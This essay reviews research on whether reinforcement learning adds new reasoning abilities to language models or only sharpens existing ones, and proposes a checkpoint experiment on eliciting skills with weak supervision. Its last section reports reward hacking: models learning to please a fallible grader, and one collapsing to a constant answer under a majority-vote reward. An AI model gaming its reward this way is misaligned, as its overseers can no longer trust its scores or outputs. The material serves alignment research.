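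### One attempt or 256

The dispute is mainly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. This training greatly improves results in mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the trained model can solve problems that the original could not.

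A single attempt per problem would not settle this, because the original model may find the right solution only occasionally. They therefore used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it, they made $n$ attempts at each problem, counted the correct ones ($c$), and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

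The ratio is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct attempt, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from over 99% to 50%.

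Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The table shows its results on the math problems used for training.

| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| After 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| After 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On new problems from the same collection, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3% and pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On 30 competition problems, a pretrained model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23.

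Lucky guesses could inflate such figures, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the models' correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems. The pretrained model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it gave sound reasoning at least once.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

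A detail of the usual training algorithm helps explain this. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same problem:

$$\text{advantage of attempt } i=\frac{\text{reward}_i-\text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If all attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that these are the problems that would extend the model's abilities. Across five models, they found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points.

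Next, in each of three rounds, they had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the student's ability, and trained the student on those solutions before resuming reinforcement learning. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points higher than at the start. But the new ability may have come from the teacher's solutions, with reinforcement learning only making it reliable.

### Evidence that training adds abilities

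Yue and colleagues did not rule out that longer or different training would do more. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue in ProRL, a 2025 study, that longer training does. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that the ProRL researchers found that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

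With an ordinary language model, it is hard to know whether an ability was already in the training text. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by pretraining a small model on an invented system of symbols. The pretraining text consisted of chains of simple replacements, such as turning "ae" into "c". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single target symbol. It earned a reward if its output had the right format and ended in that symbol.

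The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had developed shortcuts that combined replacements into a single step, which the pretraining text never demonstrated. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can go straight to "a".

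The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, using the task of simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one component at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 problems that were short enough for this method, but very few longer ones. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasingly difficult levels, with up to 16 attempts per problem. It also used a shortcut that its training had never demonstrated or required, applying it correctly on seven of nine circuits.

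The length limit creates much of the difficulty in these experiments. With a longer limit, the original models might have solved many of the problems step by step. Reinforcement learning taught them faster procedures made from steps they already knew, which is less than a wholly new ability. These shortcuts are still useful for research on elicitation, because the ones for the invented system could not have come from the pretraining text.

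How much pretraining must provide is less clear. When Abdulsalam and colleagues kept the number of simplifying steps in the pretraining text the same but made them follow one another less often, the model did not reliably develop the shortcuts. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar limit. Reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. By contrast, *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions separately, and reinforcement learning then helped it combine them.

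Some results from more realistic tasks also suggest new abilities, but the researchers sampled the models too few times to be sure. *KARL* (2026) reports that an AI agent learned to answer search questions that the starting model had failed all 16 times. However, a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts will fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on partly pretrained models improved both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, but in experiments by Yue and colleagues, the original model sometimes caught up only after more than 32 attempts.

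Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which tokens reinforcement learning changes in a model's solutions. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They generated solutions with the pretrained model, but inserted the RL-trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the pretrained model's. This affected about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the accuracy gain.

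They also tested sharpening directly, without further training, by raising the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power before sampling. A solution twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This helped a little on easier problems, but on the competition problems it was no better than always choosing the most likely next token. Reinforcement learning had therefore done more than amplify the solutions the model was already most likely to produce. But the pretrained model could do almost all of the work once it had help with a few decisions.

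These studies suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning in mathematics mostly makes existing abilities more reliable and can sometimes build new procedures from familiar parts. Most of the models were small, so training larger models for longer may add more capabilities.

### Producing an answer and knowing that it is right

If reinforcement learning only sharpens what a model learned from human text, weak supervision should still be able to elicit the resulting skill. The skill may even be easier to elicit, because training has made it more prominent. Pessimists could accept such a success without changing their view, since people had already written down the underlying knowledge. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, nobody yet knows whether weak labels can elicit them.

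However, pass@k overstates what a model can do reliably. A model that gives 256 different answers, one of them correct, gets full credit for the problem even if it can't tell which one is correct. Weak supervision has to elicit a single reliable answer. A skill can therefore be "already present" according to pass@256 and still be new for the purposes of elicitation, because the model could not reliably produce the correct answer before training.

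*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behavior that the model could already reach more reliable. By that definition, raising a success rate from 1 in 256 to 9 in 10 is elicitation. But the model may also have learned to recognize a correct solution during that training. To compare the two readings, researchers should therefore test whether a model can both produce answers and judge proposed ones.

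### Weak teachers for reasoning models

Several groups have trained reasoning models with weak supervision. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models on solutions to math problems written by small models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Their strong ceiling was a copy of the larger model trained with reinforcement learning on correct answers.

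The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter student on a standard set of math problems. The student scored 60.2% before this training, and the ceiling was 80.2%.

| Size of teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on all its solutions | Student trained only on solutions with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 32.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0% | 71.2% | 79.0% |

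The paper's abstract highlights a recovery of about 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning. That figure comes from the 79.0% in the last column, which required known correct answers to filter the teacher's solutions. Without the filter, the student recovered 58% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. Measured recovery can also be substantial even when training makes the student worse. Training on all of the smaller teacher's solutions recovered 41% of the gap, although the student's score fell by eight points.

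In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into the rewards by replacing the correct answers to a chosen share of the problems with the model's most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science when 70% of the answers had been replaced. Llama models did worse once half had been replaced, and so did Qwen models on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and connections), which are rare in pretraining text.

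This gives the optimistic reading some support, because the wrong answers should have been easy for the models to copy. But the pattern also fits the mild form of the pessimistic reading. Bad labels did the least harm where the pretraining text had probably covered the subject well. They also harmed Llama much less after the researchers trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on written reasoning.

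The researchers had also removed every problem a model failed in all 16 attempts. The rewards could therefore only strengthen solutions the model already sometimes produced, so this is mainly a test of sharpening.

In some newer methods, the teacher grades every token. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, paired teachers of about 4 billion parameters with students of about 8 billion. In the standard method, the student writes a solution and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which leaves it little room to depart from the teacher's predictions. Students trained this way improved quickly, then leveled off without moving well beyond their teachers.

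Their own method uses the teacher only as a guide. A program checks the student's answers, and this determines the direction of each update. The method then enlarges the part of the update that lies along the change that reinforcement learning had made in the teacher:

$$\tilde g = g+\lambda\,(d\cdot g)\,d$$

Here $g$ is the student's own update, $d$ is the direction of the teacher's change, scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. If the student's update is (3, 4), the teacher's direction is (1, 0) and $\lambda$ is 1, the new update is (6, 4). Students reached their teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone, and then surpassed that level. But they received correct rewards throughout, so Park and colleagues show that a weak teacher can speed up learning, but not that it can replace correct answers.

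None of these studies measured whether weak labels can bring out a skill that the student had previously gained through reinforcement learning.

### Following one training run

Researchers could test this directly with checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Yao and colleagues did something similar for pretraining. They left each checkpoint's parameters unchanged and trained only a simple linear layer on top, and they repeated the training with five random seeds. The same design would work for reinforcement learning:

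1. Train a pretrained model on a task with an exact checker, and save checkpoints along the way.
2. Collect a fixed set of proposed solutions, half of them correct. Have a small model label them as the weak supervisor.
3. Train one copy of each checkpoint on the weak labels and another on correct labels, then test both on new solutions.
4. Plot the PGR at each checkpoint against the share of the gap that reinforcement learning has created.

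The invented symbol system would suit the experiment because researchers know everything in the pretraining text and can check every step. The models would judge whether a proposed shortcut is valid.

Let $W$ be the weak supervisor's accuracy, $C_0$ the strong ceiling before reinforcement learning and $C_t$ the ceiling at checkpoint $t$. The share of the gap that comes from reinforcement learning is

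$$r_t=\frac{C_t-C_0}{C_t-W}$$

The following figures are invented and assume a supervisor with 60% accuracy. If the optimistic reading is right, the weak labels bring out new skills as well as old ones, and the PGR stays flat:

| Checkpoint | Strong ceiling | Share of gap from reinforcement learning | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 70% | 0% | 66% | 0.6 |
| Early | 75% | 33% | 69% | 0.6 |
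| Middle | 80% | 50% | 72% | 0.6 |
| Late | 90% | 67% | 78% | 0.6 |

On the strong form of the pessimistic reading, the labels bring out only what the model had learned from human text. The student stops improving while the ceiling keeps rising:

| Checkpoint | Strong ceiling | Share of gap from reinforcement learning | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 70% | 0% | 66% | 0.6 |
| Early | 75% | 33% | 66% | 0.4 |
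| Middle | 80% | 50% | 66% | 0.3 |
| Late | 90% | 67% | 66% | 0.2 |

In the pessimistic case, the PGR falls along a straight line. If the student gains nothing from reinforcement learning, then

$$\text{PGR}_t=\text{PGR}_0\times(1-r_t)$$

A result between the two would fit the mild form. For example, a student that recovered 30% of the new ability would reach 72% at the last checkpoint, with a PGR of 0.4.

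The early checkpoints need the most test questions because the gap is still small. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of the student's accuracy would be about 0.7 percentage points at the start. The gap there is 10 points, so the standard error of the PGR would be about 0.07, falling to about 0.02 at the last checkpoint.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

PGR could fall for reasons unrelated to where the skill came from, such as a widening gap between supervisor and student as training proceeds. In the OpenAI chess experiment, PGR fell as students got larger, without any reinforcement learning. Researchers should therefore repeat the test with more accurate supervisors at later checkpoints, so that the gap stays at 10 points. When the ceiling is 80%, the supervisor would need to be 70% accurate. That is also the pretrained model's ceiling, so the whole gap would come from reinforcement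 learning.

Differences in difficulty could also mislead researchers, because reinforcement learning may help mostly on hard questions, where weak labels are worst. If the supervisor is right on 65% of the questions the pretrained model could judge, but on only 50% of those the model learned to judge through reinforcement learning, its labels for the second group are no better than coin tosses. Researchers should compare questions that have equally accurate weak labels and are equally difficult, measured for example by the number of simple replacements they require.

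The most important comparison is with a pretrained model of equal skill. Researchers could continue pretraining the original model on text that explains the shortcuts until its ceiling also reaches 80%. The two models would then have the same size and accuracy, but one would have learned the skill from text and the other through reinforcement learning. If the same weak labels gave a PGR of 0.6 for the text-trained model and 0.3 for the other, the way a model learns the skill would affect how easily it can be elicited. If both scored 0.3, the skill would be hard to elicit either way.

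Training another copy with random rewards for the same number of steps would also help. If its PGR fell too, the training process itself would be making the model harder to supervise, regardless of what the model had learned.

### When the reasoning gives the skill away

Reasoning models usually write out their thoughts before they answer. A model that has discovered a shortcut may explain it in words, and the weak labels then only have to teach the model to act on its own explanation. That would be useful in practice, but it would provide little evidence about knowledge that remains hidden in the model's activations, since people could read the explanation and perhaps check it themselves.

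Researchers should run the checkpoint experiment once with written reasoning and once with an immediate verdict. Each version needs its own strong ceiling, because a model may be unable to use a skill without writing out the steps.

Even the style of the reasoning can matter. The trained model that Zhang and colleagues studied usually began its solutions with "Alright". When they forced the pretrained model to begin with that word, its accuracy rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, which is 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Weak examples could produce a sizable improvement just by changing how a model starts its solutions. Training a copy only on the style of the answers would show how much of the PGR comes from style.

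However, written reasoning does not always reveal how a model reached its answer. Rahman and colleagues had another model check whether the written steps supported the final answer. When Llama correctly answered math problems it had trained on, its steps often did not support the answers, which suggests that it had memorized them. Letting such a model write out its reasoning would not reveal the skill.

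### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning improves a model's score, which is only as accurate as the grader that assigns it. If the grader is a person or another model, training may teach the trained model to predict the grader's scores, including the mistaken ones. That would make a human simulator more readily available as the trained model becomes more capable.

Graders can quickly become unreliable under this kind of pressure. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes tests in which a learned grader chose one program from many candidates. As selection pressure increased, a measure of the grader's reliability fell from 0.94 to 0.32, while an exact checker kept producing better results. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote. One model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps as it learned to give the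 same answer every time.

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can reward the wrong thing. In *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), a small model had to find the smallest set of features sufficient for a task. The checker was exact, but the reward put more weight on including every necessary feature than on leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 steps, the reward had risen slightly, and the share of answers with exactly the smallest set had fallen from 58% to 33%.

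In the checkpoint experiment, a falling PGR might therefore mean that the model had learned to imitate a grader, rather than that skills from reinforcement learning are hard to elicit. Researchers could separate these explanations by starting two training runs from the same pretrained model, with one graded by an exact program and the other by a judge with known, humanlike errors. They would score all the students against the truth rather than the reward.

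If the PGR fell only in the run with the fallible judge, the likely cause would be imitation, and better grading might prevent it. If it fell equally in both runs, and the pretrained model of equal skill did not show the same drop, pessimists would have good evidence that weak labels are poor at eliciting capabilities a model discovered through reinforcement learning.
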